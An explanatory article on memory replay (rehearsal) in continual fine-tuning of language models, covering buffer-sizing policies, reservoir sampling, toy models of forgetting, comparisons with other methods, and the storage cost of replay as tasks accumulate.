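# Memory replay in continual fine-tuning of language models and its storage cost as tasks accumulate

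## What is continual fine-tuning, and what is a replay buffer?

Continual fine-tuning means training a pretrained language model on several tasks, one after another. The model usually gets worse at earlier tasks as it learns later ones. A simple countermeasure is memory replay, also called rehearsal or experience replay. It involves keeping some examples from earlier tasks and mixing them into the training data for each new task. Under some storage rules, the space these examples take up grows with every task.

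A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P over the tokens of the text, where P is the probability the model gave to the right token. The value of −log P is 0.69 when P is 0.5 and 4.6 when P is 0.01. Fine-tuning applies the same kind of loss to a much smaller set of examples, each a prompt paired with the desired response. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, defines both losses.

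Fine-tuning doesn't have to update all the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it, BA, which is the product of two thin matrices. The pair is called a LoRA adapter. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows together hold 65,536. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the model's weights. After training, the owner can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed, or keep the adapter as a separate file.

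### Tasks in sequence

A task stream is the sequence of training sets D₁, D₂, …, D_T for T tasks, in the order they arrive. A typical one comes from the TRACE benchmark and has eight tasks, including classifying the stance of a text, summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions and simplifying German news. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses TRACE with 5,000 training examples per task.

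Forgetting is the drop in performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. The loss on D₅ does not measure how well the model still performs on D₁, so training on D₅ can change any weight the model needs for D₁.

Forgetting is easy to confuse with interference, where two tasks require incompatible behaviour from one network. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) distinguished the two using agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated 3D world. Separate networks, one for each of three tasks, earned average rewards of 29.2, 8.8 and 19.9. One network trained on all three tasks at once did slightly better on each, so the tasks were compatible. A network trained on the tasks in turn, with the same total experience, earned only 18.0, 5.0 and 10.9, so the order of the data caused the drop.

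Joint training, which means training on all tasks at once, is the usual reference point for continual methods. One reason not to use it is that later tasks may not exist yet when training starts. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that adapt a general model to medicine, law or finance and then have to keep updating it as requirements change, under limits of privacy, computing power, cost and latency. Retraining on everything each time a task arrives also means processing the earlier data repeatedly. With 20 tasks of equal size, the owner would process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 task-sized datasets, against 20 for training on each task once.

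The old data is not always available. The developers of Jupiter-N, a model fine-tuned from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, mixed part of that model's original post-training data into their own. They could do this because Nemotron 3 Super is fully open and that data is public, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). Most firms that start from someone else's model cannot get its original data, and some may not keep the data from their own earlier tasks. Firms without the old data can sample examples of old tasks from the model itself (self-generated replay) or use an example-free method, which keeps no examples of earlier tasks, real or generated.

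### The replay objective

The replay buffer is the set of past examples that the owner keeps. It forms part of the persistent storage, which means everything kept from one task to the next besides the base model: examples, adapters, statistics about old tasks. While the model trains on a new task, replay minimises a sum of two losses, which Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, write in this form:

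$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{buffer}}$$

Here L_new is the average loss on the new task's examples, L_buffer is the average loss on examples drawn from the buffer, and λ sets the weight of the old tasks. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to plain sequential fine-tuning. If the buffer holds every past example and all tasks are the same size, setting λ = t − 1 while learning task t gives the joint training objective, up to a constant factor. If λ stays at 1, the new task has as much weight as all the old ones together, so by the eleventh task each earlier one has a tenth of the new task's weight.

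In practice the weighting usually comes from the make-up of the batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update. One step in the procedure of Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 examples from the current task.
2. Draw 32 examples from the buffer.
3. Run all 96 through the model and average their cross-entropy losses.
4. Compute the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises that average fastest, and move the adapter's weights a small distance the opposite way.

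The average loss over the 96 examples equals two thirds of (L_new + ½ L_buffer), so training on this batch uses λ = ½. If a weight change would help the new task but hurt the old ones, the gradients from the two parts of the batch oppose each other along that change, and the update falls between them.

The replay ratio is the number of replayed examples per new example, here 32 replayed to 64 new, or 1:2. Hazard and colleagues also allow for replay only at every k-th step, and with k = 2 the ratio would fall to 1:4. Published ratios vary widely. Rolnick and colleagues mostly used 1:1. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, also used 1:1, adding ten stored images to every ten new ones. de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, used ratios as low as 1:100.

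The replay ratio does not depend on the size of the buffer. A buffer of 50 examples can supply half of every batch if those examples are reused, and a buffer of a million can supply one example in a hundred.

### Measuring forgetting

To score a continual method, researchers test the model on every task after each stage of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arranged the results in a T × T table and defined the two measures that most later work reports. Take an invented stream of three tasks with these accuracies, in per cent:

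| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| After training on task 2 | 84 | 90 | 15 |
| After training on task 3 | 62 | 82 | 81 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (62 + 82 + 81) / 3 = 75. Backward transfer is the mean change from the diagonal, which shows accuracy on each task just after the model learned it, to the bottom row. Task 1 fell from 80 to 62 (−18) and task 2 from 90 to 82 (−8), so backward transfer is −13. Task 3 is excluded because no task came after it. Negative backward transfer means forgetting, while a positive value would mean that later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones.

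Chaudhry and colleagues instead measure the drop from each task's best score. Task 1 peaked at 84 during training on task 2, so its drop is 22 and the average drop is 15. The two measures can therefore differ by a few points on the same run, and in sign.

Neither the final average nor backward transfer is enough alone. A model that barely changes after the first task will show almost no forgetting but will also have learned almost nothing. The TRACE results of Chen, Zhu and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, include a milder case. Plain sequential fine-tuning ended with a final average of 55.0 and a backward transfer of −13.9. Another method, SDFT, uses a KL penalty, a loss term that penalises changes in the model's predicted token probabilities relative to a copy of the model. Its backward transfer was −1.0, much better than the −4.3 of ordinary replay,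 but its final average was lower, 61.2 against 62.6, in good part because it ended at 27.8 on meeting summaries, where replay reached 59.7.

The word "accuracy" is also used loosely for such streams. TRACE scores classification by exact match, summaries by their overlap with a reference text, and simplified news by another formula, so its final average combines scores in which a point means different things.

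### Three ways to size the buffer

The buffer's owner sets a rule in advance for how much it holds. Nearly all work on language models uses one of three rules.

With a fixed quota, the buffer stores m examples from each past task, so its size grows by m with each new task.

With a fixed percentage, the buffer keeps a share r of each task's data. *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2022) defines the training set for task i as all of Dᵢ plus a share r of every earlier dataset, so r = 0 means no memory and r = 1 means joint training. The paper tests r = 0, 0.25% and 1%. If tasks are equally large, this is the same as a fixed quota of examples per task. Otherwise, a task with ten times the data gets ten times the space in the buffer.

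If the buffer has a fixed total size of M examples, the tasks share that space, and each new task reduces the share of the others. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each task M/T examples when they knew the number of tasks, T, in advance, and noted that otherwise the share can shrink as tasks arrive. Hazard and colleagues set the total to 2% of all the training data. On their longer stream, of 15 classification datasets with 1,000 examples each, that is about 300 examples. The first task can use all 300, but by the end each task has 20.

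| Policy | Examples stored after T tasks | Examples per past task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota m | m × T | m |
| Fixed percentage r | r × all data so far | r × that task's data |
| Fixed total M | M | M / T, shrinking |

A replay percentage in a paper's abstract can refer to different policies. Scialom and colleagues' 1% means 1,000 stored examples for each past dataset, so the total grows as datasets are added. In the TRACE experiments, 1% means 1% of the new task's 5,000 examples, split among all earlier tasks. That is 50 replayed examples in total, or about seven per earlier task when the eighth task arrives.

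### Reservoir sampling

An owner who fixes the buffer's total size may not know how long the stream will be, and cannot keep every example until the end to draw a fair sample. Reservoir sampling, which Jeffrey Vitter analysed in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), draws a fair sample in one pass. The first M examples go into the buffer. When the n-th example arrives, for any n above M, the procedure draws a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is M or less, the new example overwrites the one at that position; otherwise it is discarded.

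Each of the n examples seen so far has the same chance, M/n, of being in the buffer. The new example enters with probability M/n. If the claim held one step earlier, each older example was in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1). The new example replaces it with probability 1/n, so it stays with probability (n − 1)/n. Multiplying M/(n − 1) by (n − 1)/n gives M/n. With M = 100, every example has a 10% chance of being in the buffer after 1,000 examples and a 1% chance after 10,000.

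Reservoir sampling doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins, so it is the standard choice when data arrives without task labels. It gives every example an equal chance of being kept, so each task's expected share of the buffer is proportional to its size, and a small buffer can lose a task altogether. If 50 equally large tasks share 50 places, each task has about a 36% chance of having no examples in the buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues found that reservoir sampling did best overall on streams of image tasks, but with fewer than three places per class it often evicted early classes entirely, and rules that guaranteed every class a place did better. When the task boundaries are known, giving each task a guaranteed quota and sampling randomly within it can avoid the problem.

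### Where the idea comes from

The argument for mixing old and new material is older than language models and comes partly from the study of amnesia. Damage to the brain's hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares remote ones. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) explained this by proposing that the hippocampal system stores new experiences quickly and then reinstates them in the neocortex, whose connections change a little each time. They drew on simulated neural networks, which discover the structure shared by many items only if they learn the items gradually and interleaved. A replay buffer plays roughly the role they gave the hippocampus.

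In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards of its own actions, replay began as a way to speed up learning rather than prevent forgetting. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, tested it as one of three ways to do so. The system in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) stored its last N experiences and trained on random draws from them, because consecutive moments of a game are too alike to be efficient training data. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) noted that replay reduces the new experience an agent needs but takes more computation and memory, which are often easier to supply. A buffer of the last N experiences doesn't prevent forgetting over a long stream, because N new experiences replace everything older.

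Rolnick and colleagues used replay to reduce forgetting, and added a KL penalty on the replayed experiences. In 2019 de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on a stream of 575,000 examples from five text classification datasets, making one update on 100 stored examples for every 10,000 new ones. Scialom and colleagues applied replay to a model that follows written instructions. The model had already been trained on 50 datasets, and they taught it eight more tasks in a row, including writing haiku and answering questions about COVID-19.

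Jiang and colleagues (2026) list replay among the most commonly used methods for updating models in practice. It also has quite specialised uses. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a model with two billion weights that translates plain-language requests into settings for a computing platform. Replay removed most of the model's forgetting but required memory for the stored examples. The planned next step is a version without replay, for platforms that are not allowed to keep past data or cannot spare the resources.

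## How far does replaying stored examples limit forgetting, and why?

In most tests on language models, replay prevents most of the forgetting, even when the buffer holds only 1% or 2% of the old data. On long sequences of tasks, it still tends to score several points below joint training. A model with two weights is enough to explain why so few examples prevent so much forgetting.

### A model with two weights

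The model takes an input (x₁, x₂) and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 0, so it requires w₁ = 0 and leaves w₂ free. The new task has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 1, so it requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (w₁, w₂) start at (0, 0), which solves the old task.

With half the squared error as the loss, the new task's loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which falls equally fast whichever weight rises. Gradient descent therefore raises both weights together and stops at (0.5, 0.5). The new example is now right, but the output on the old one is 0.5 instead of 0. The point (0, 1) would have satisfied both tasks, but every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the new example equally well, and gradient descent ends at the one nearest to its start. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same property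 for linear models with any number of weights. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) describes training on a stream of such tasks as projecting the old weights onto the solutions of each new task in turn.

Replay adds the old example's loss, ½w₁². The sum of the two losses is zero only at (0, 1). With a step size of 0.5, the weights move as follows:

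| Step | New task alone | New task with replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.625) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.19, 0.69) |
| 20 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.01, 0.99) |

The first step is the same in both columns because the model starts with no error on the old example, so that example contributes no gradient. Replay has an effect only once some forgetting has happened. After that, the old example keeps pushing w₁ back towards 0, leaving w₂ to fit the new task. The weight λ on the old loss changes the speed and the path, but any λ above 0 leads to (0, 1).

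Here, replay only has to select, among the many solutions to the new task, one that also solves the old task. A single stored example can do that because the old task doesn't have to be taught again. Large language models usually have many solutions available too, because they have far more weights than a typical fine-tuning set can determine. But an old task that imposes a thousand independent requirements needs more than one stored example, and a model too small to solve both tasks can only reach a compromise that depends on λ.

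Language models train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses that case by treating the model as a blend of an old and a new behaviour. If the training data contains only the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old behaviour zero weight, even though the model could represent it perfectly. The best fit depends only on the data, so replay can change it only by adding old examples to the training data.

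### Stored examples as a constraint

Two examples interfere when a step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other. We can detect this with the dot product of their gradients, which is found by multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If it is positive, a small step on one example also lowers the loss on the other, and if it is negative, the step raises it. At step 2 of the replay run above, the new task's gradient is (−0.25, −0.25) and the old task's is (0.25, 0). Their dot product is −0.0625, so the tasks interfere.

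Ordinary replay adds the two gradients, which partly cancel. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, uses the stored examples only to check each step:

1. Compute the gradient g on the new examples.
2. For each earlier task k, compute the gradient g_k on its stored examples.
3. If g has a non-negative dot product with every g_k, take the step as it is.
4. Otherwise, replace g with the closest vector that has a non-negative dot product with every g_k.

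If only one earlier task objects, the replacement is

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_k}{g_k \cdot g_k}\, g_k$$

In the two-weight model at (0.25, 0.5), this turns (−0.25, −0.25) into (0, −0.25). Only w₂ then moves, until training ends at (0.25, 0.75). GEM stops the old task from getting worse but does not undo the earlier damage, whereas ordinary replay would have brought w₁ back to 0.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose constraints because they expected a model that minimised the loss on a small memory to overfit it. They also rejected freezing the model's old predictions, since that would rule out improvement on earlier tasks, which their constraints allow. They tested GEM on a stream of 20 tasks, each with 1,000 images of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, GEM reached a final average accuracy of 86% and a backward transfer of +5 points,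 compared with 53% and −8 points for plain sequential training. With five passes per task, plain training fell to 43% accuracy and a backward transfer of −40 points, while GEM reached 89% accuracy, the same as one network trained on the shuffled data.

GEM computes a separate gradient for every earlier task at every step. On the rotated digits, training took 135 seconds with GEM and 11 without. GEM also adds a constraint for each earlier task, and according to *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024), after many tasks these constraints can leave so few permitted update directions that the model learns new tasks very poorly. A-GEM, a successor that needs less computation, applies one constraint to the average loss on a random sample from all the old tasks (*Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, 2019). It therefore allows one old task to get worse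 if others improve enough to compensate.

### Replay against other methods

Hazard and colleagues compared ordinary replay with several families of continual learning methods on T5, an older Google language model. Their short stream had four text classification datasets, covering news, product reviews, encyclopedia entries and questions from Yahoo Answers, with 5,000 training examples each. Their long stream of 15 datasets added tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained LoRA adapters for one pass over each dataset, with a 2% buffer and a replay ratio of 1:2. They ran each stream in three orders and tested on 500 examples per dataset.

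| Method | Final average accuracy, 4 tasks (%) | 15 tasks (%) | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential LoRA | 39.3 | 4.2 | Copied |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 47.9 | 44.8 | Copied |
| O-LoRA | 75.4 | 68.8 | Copied |
| Reservoir replay | 76.9 | 69.1 | Own runs |
| SuRe replay | 77.2 | 72.1 | Own runs |
| SuRe replay with averaged adapter | 78.1 | 75.1 | Own runs |
| Progressive Prompts | 76.1 | 78.4 | Copied |
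| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.3 | Copied |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task and keeps it orthogonal to the earlier ones. SuRe fills its replay buffer with the examples to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and its stronger version also keeps a slowly moving average of the adapter's weights. Progressive Prompts learns a separate prompt for each task and needs each input's task label at test time.

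Sequential LoRA ended at 4.2% on the long stream, which is worse than guessing, probably because the model was answering nearly everything with labels from recent tasks. Plain reservoir replay recovered about 90% of the gap between sequential LoRA and joint training on the long stream, and about 92% on the short stream.

The smaller differences in the table are much weaker evidence. Hazard and colleagues took the figures marked "copied", including the joint training score, from a 2024 paper by Qiao and Mahdavi. Replay's 0.3-point lead over O-LoRA therefore comes from comparing runs by different research groups, and it is far smaller than the effect of the training settings. When Hazard and colleagues reran SuRe replay with another paper's settings, its score on the long stream rose from 72.1% to 77.3%.

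They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to replay, because they often set replay without task boundaries against methods that know the boundaries, such as O-LoRA, which has to know when to start a new adapter. The reservoir replay in the table also lacks task boundaries. To give replay this information, they allotted each dataset an equal number of places in a 300-example buffer and filled them with randomly chosen examples once training on that dataset had finished. At a replay ratio of 1:2 this scored 73.4%, against 71.0% without boundaries. The benefit was only 0.4 points at 1:16, and at 1:8 the version without boundaries did better. The argument holds when replay is plentiful, but it doesn't explain every weak result for replay in the literature.

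Forgetting accounts for only part of the remaining gap between replay and joint training. Reservoir replay finished the long stream 3.8 points below its average performance during the stream, but 7.2 points below joint training.

The gap between plain replay and joint training was much wider on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Hazard and colleagues tested in only one task order per stream. On 15 tasks, sequential fine-tuning ended at 22.9%, plain replay at 50.5% and joint training at 69.1%. On four tasks, plain replay reached 65.8% and joint training 76.0%. SuRe replay reached 68.5% on the 15-task stream, so replaying old examples could still nearly match joint training, but replaying a random sample of them did not. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that replay's success on T5 may not carry over to newer models at the same settings.

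### From eight new tasks to whole languages

The idea that a 1% buffer is enough comes largely from Scialom and colleagues, whose 2022 model Continual-T0 learned eight new tasks with a buffer of that size. At the end of training, the version with 3 billion weights kept 98.0% of the performance it reached when fine-tuned on each task alone, and the version with 11 billion kept 99.8%. Reversing the order of the tasks made little difference. The models also kept most of their ability on 12 datasets that were in neither the original training data nor the buffer, where the larger model's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 64.4%.

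The 1% replay rate still added a lot of old data. Across the 50 datasets the model already knew, it came to 50,000 examples, or one for every two new ones when the new task had 100,000. The sequence of new tasks was also short compared with what the model had already learned, and Scialom and colleagues asked whether the result would hold for hundreds or thousands of tasks.

They attributed the success to pretraining, because a much smaller pretrained model also kept most of its performance while a randomly initialised one did not. The randomly initialised model is weak evidence for this, because it never learned the tasks properly, even one at a time, and so had little to forget.

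Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, found a similar effect in small versions of BERT and ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. They trained these models from scratch on a synthetic reasoning task. Each input defines a chain of symbols, in which every symbol equals the previous one combined with a reflection of a triangle, and the model must work out each symbol's value. The models learned three tasks in sequence, each built on a different reflection. Without replay, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell to nearly zero. Storing 1% of the earlier training examples and mixing them into later training removed almost all of the forgetting, and earlier learning still helped the models with later tasks.

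Replay preserved the separate skills but did not combine them. Redman and colleagues also tested the models on chains that mixed elements from different tasks. The small ALBERT model scored about 35% without replay and nearly 60% with it, against 85% when trained directly on the mixed chains. The replay buffer held only examples from individual tasks, so it contained no mixed chains. Adding chains that joined old and new elements raised ALBERT to about its direct-training score, but BERT stayed below its own direct-training score.

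Replay also works on a much larger scale when the developer keeps all the old data. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained models with 99 million to 6 billion weights on English, then French, then German, using 100 billion tokens of each. They stored all the data on disk and filled 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch with old text. For the model with 560 million weights, the final loss averaged over the three languages was about 3.3 without replay and 3.0 with 50% replay, with 25% in between. When they added Arabic and Japanese in a test with a one-billion-weight model, forgetting grew with the number of languages for most methods, but not for 50% replay combined with a technique that favours gradients that point in similar directions.

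The Reptile technique pulls the weights most of the way back towards an earlier copy every 500 batches. To a first approximation, this favours positive dot products between the gradients of successive batches, so training moves towards weights where old and new text interfere less. Used with replay, it raised the 6-billion-weight model's average score on three English benchmarks to 77.1, compared with 72.6 for joint training from scratch. Abbes and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that learning the languages in order may have helped. They studied pretraining with an unlimited buffer, so their results give little indication of how small a fine-tuning buffer can be.

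### When replay helps less, or does harm

Replay reuses a small buffer many times, so the model may memorise it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato feared that this would ruin performance on the rest of the old task. Chaudhry and colleagues found in 2019 that storing even one image per class improved accuracy on test images, although the model had memorised the stored ones. A 2021 study by Verwimp and colleagues, cited by Mahdaviyeh and colleagues, found that replay kept the weights in a region where the loss on old tasks was low, but could also pull them towards an unstable part of that region, which hurt performance on new inputs.

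Memorising the buffer was harmless in the two-weight model because the buffer contained the whole old task. Suppose instead the model has three weights, all starting at 0, and the old task has two kinds of example. One kind requires w₁ = 0 and the other requires w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. The new task requires w₂ = 1.

- Training on the new task alone ends at (0, 1, 0). Old examples of the first kind are still right, and those of the second kind are off by 1.
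- Replaying only an example of the second kind ends at (−0.5, 1, −0.5). That kind is now right, but examples of the first kind are off by 0.5.
- Replaying one example of each kind ends at (0, 1, −1), where everything is right.

If the old task has ten examples of the first kind and one of the second, replaying only the second kind raises the total squared error on the old task from 1 to 2.5. The replayed example forces a change in w₁, and the buffer has no examples of the first kind to counteract it.

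Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that replay can increase forgetting. For any length T, they construct a stream of tasks on which average forgetting shrinks in proportion to 1/T without replay, but stays above a fixed level, regardless of T, when one badly chosen example is replayed. The examples contain no noise, and a single set of weights solves every task. They also prove that, for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, even when the number of replayed examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

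Replay cannot hurt when training without it would cause no forgetting, because the stored examples then already have zero error and produce no gradient. For two tasks, it is also safe on average when the directions that the tasks leave unconstrained are more than 45 degrees apart.

Replay can increase forgetting in neural networks as well as in linear models. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell handwritten 0s from 6s, and then 1s from 7s. Replaying two examples from the first task increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. When the first task was 0s against 1s and the second was 6s against 7s, replay helped at every buffer size they tried. They suspect that telling 0s from 6s is harder and therefore depends more on which examples are in the buffer. They tested only simple networks and at most ten replayed examples. For language models, the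 result suggests that replay may increase forgetting when the buffer covers very little of each old task, but it is not evidence that replay with hundreds of examples usually does.

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that a learner can forget an early task even when it replays all past data, if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. Learning the tasks with stronger signals first can help prevent this.

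Replay can also be too weak to protect a fragile skill. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examines an adapter that had learned to reason by training repeatedly on the same solutions. In one stress test, the adapter lost 72.9 points after later training without replay. A small amount of replay reduced the loss to 39.6 points, still far above the 3-point limit set in advance for concluding that replay had prevented the damage.

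Replaying more old examples takes up training that could have gone to the new task. If a developer draws batches uniformly from a buffer of all data so far, the chance of drawing a new example falls as the buffer grows, which is why Abbes and colleagues fix the share of old text in each batch. *Forget About It* (2025) measures the trade-off on a model that learned mathematics and then law. Raising replay from 1% to 10% of the input tokens improved the mathematics score by about 1.3 points and lowered the law score by about 1.0, although the mathematics scores were uncertain by about a point. These percentages understate the amount of replay, because fine-tuning counts the loss only on the answers and the law answers were short. Replay at 1% of the input tokens supplied about 11% of the tokens that counted towards the loss, and replay at 10% supplied 56%.

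GEM-style constraints involve the same trade-off. According to *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024), tightening them improves performance on old tasks but reduces progress on the new one. In image models, *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that a large buffer reduced forgetting but weakened the learning signal from new classes.

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in continued pretraining on legal and German text with the amount of training fixed, more replay reduced forgetting but worsened learning of the new domain. Even with a fixed 32% share of replay, the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model still forgot most the same kinds of knowledge that it forgot most without replay. The paper's method instead fills each place in the batch with whichever example, old or new, has the most loss left to recover. In training on legal text, loss on general text rose by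 0.071 with this method, compared with 0.125 with a fixed 10% share, and the model learned the legal text equally well. Qwen3.5-9B's original pretraining data is not available, so the researchers replayed Nemotron's data instead, and the rise fell from 0.075 to 0.031. The gains on Qwen's benchmark scores were smaller, probably because Nemotron's data was a poor match for the abilities those benchmarks measure.

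## How much storage does replay need as the number of tasks grows?

Replaying stored text takes very little storage. A buffer with 100 examples of 500 tokens for every past task takes up about 3 MB after 15 tasks and 2 GB after 10,000, while a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. A method needs much more storage if it also keeps numbers that the model computed, such as its predicted probabilities, or a separate adapter for each task.

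### The three buffer policies in bytes

Let b be the size of an average example in bytes. With a fixed quota of m examples per task, the buffer after T tasks takes up

$$S_{\text{quota}} = T \times m \times b$$

If replay keeps m examples from each task, the buffer holds (T − 1) × m examples while the model trains on the T-th task. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses this setting. The owner adds m examples from the T-th task only if another task may follow.

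With a fixed percentage r, where task i has Nᵢ examples, the buffer takes up

$$S_{\text{percentage}} = r \times b \times (N_1 + N_2 + \dots + N_T)$$

The storage also grows in proportion to the number of tasks, T, if the tasks are about the same size. With a fixed total of M examples, the buffer takes up M × b bytes for any T, where b is the average number of bytes per example.

The value of b depends on how programs store text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), which compares models that read tokens with models that read single bytes, counts 4 bytes per token because each token's number is a 32-bit integer. It also puts the average token at 4.5 bytes of raw text, so storing the text itself takes about the same space. At 4 bytes per token, an example of 500 tokens takes 2,000 bytes, or 2 KB.

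The table applies the three policies to such examples. The percentage column assumes tasks of 100,000 examples, as in Scialom and colleagues' experiments, and a 1% share. The last two columns assume the 300-example buffer that Hazard and colleagues used for their 15-task stream.

| Tasks | Fixed quota, 100 per task | Fixed percentage, 1% of 100,000 | Fixed total, 300 examples | Examples per task under the fixed total |
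|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 MB | 30 MB | 0.6 MB | 20 |
| 100 | 20 MB | 200 MB | 0.6 MB | 3 |
| 1,000 | 200 MB | 2 GB | 0.6 MB | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2 GB | 20 GB | 0.6 MB | 0.03 |

At 1,000 tasks, a 300-example buffer leaves at least 700 tasks with no examples. Reservoir sampling would leave about 740 with none, because some tasks would have more than one example by chance. Keeping 20 examples per task, as the buffer did at T = 15, would take 40 MB, about 39 MB more than the capped buffer.

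### Why researchers cap the buffer anyway

*Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020), a doctoral thesis on replay, requires memory and computation to stay below a fixed limit at every step because the number of tasks may be unlimited. However, it accepts methods whose memory grows with the number of tasks if that number is finite and the budget is generous. *ProDER* (2025), on predicting faults in electricity grids, rejects storing all past data because the memory needed grows linearly with the number of tasks.

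Whether linear growth is a problem depends on how much storage each task adds, which varies with the type of data. Lesort's robot experiments used 224 × 224-pixel colour images, which take up 150 KB each uncompressed, as much as 75 of the text examples above. Text is often small enough to keep every example instead of a sample. At 2 KB each, all 5,000 training examples of a TRACE task take up 10 MB, and 1,000 such tasks take up 10 GB.

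In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes and colleagues stored 100 billion tokens of text per language on disk, which would take up 400 GB per language at 4 bytes per token. Their code fetches stored text in the background, so the buffer doesn't have to fit in RAM.

Lesort also required the memory to hold fewer examples than the learner has seen, arguing that otherwise the model could always be retrained from scratch, making the problem uninteresting. For text, this argument overstates the importance of storage. An owner who can afford to store every example may still be unable to afford the time to retrain on them, or may have no legal right to keep the data.

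A method's storage can also look bounded when only part of it is. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) points out that a fixed-size adapter does not imply a fixed amount of stored replay data. Conversely, a method can keep a small, fixed buffer but add a new adapter for every task, which usually takes more storage.

### Storing the model's old predictions

Replay methods that add a KL penalty require storing either the model's earlier predictions on the replayed examples or the old model, which can recompute them.

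In a classifier with few classes, storing the model's predictions takes almost no extra space. *ProDER* tests DER++, a replay method that stores the model's raw score for every class with each example. With 11 classes, the scores add 44 bytes to an example of 2,456 bytes, or less than 2%.

A language model instead gives a score to every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 16-bit numbers, the scores take 256 KB per position, or 128 MB for an example of 500 tokens, which is 64,000 times the size of the text. Keeping the scores for 100 examples takes 12.8 GB per task. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) makes the same calculation for a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens and 32-bit numbers and gets 129 KB per position. At that size, storing the scores for C4, a web text collection of about 2 trillion tokens, would take about 260 million GB.

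The penalty often covers only the response, so there is no need to store logits for the prompt. If the response makes up a tenth of each example, storage falls to 12.8 MB per example, which is still 6,400 times the size of the text.

A replay buffer can store only the k highest token scores at each position. Each entry takes 6 bytes, 4 for the token's ID and 2 for its score. With k = 256, a 500-token example takes 768 KB.

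*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that storing top scores for 536,258 reasoning examples took 116 GB, or about 216 KB per example. At that rate, keeping 100 examples per task for replay would take about 22 MB per task.

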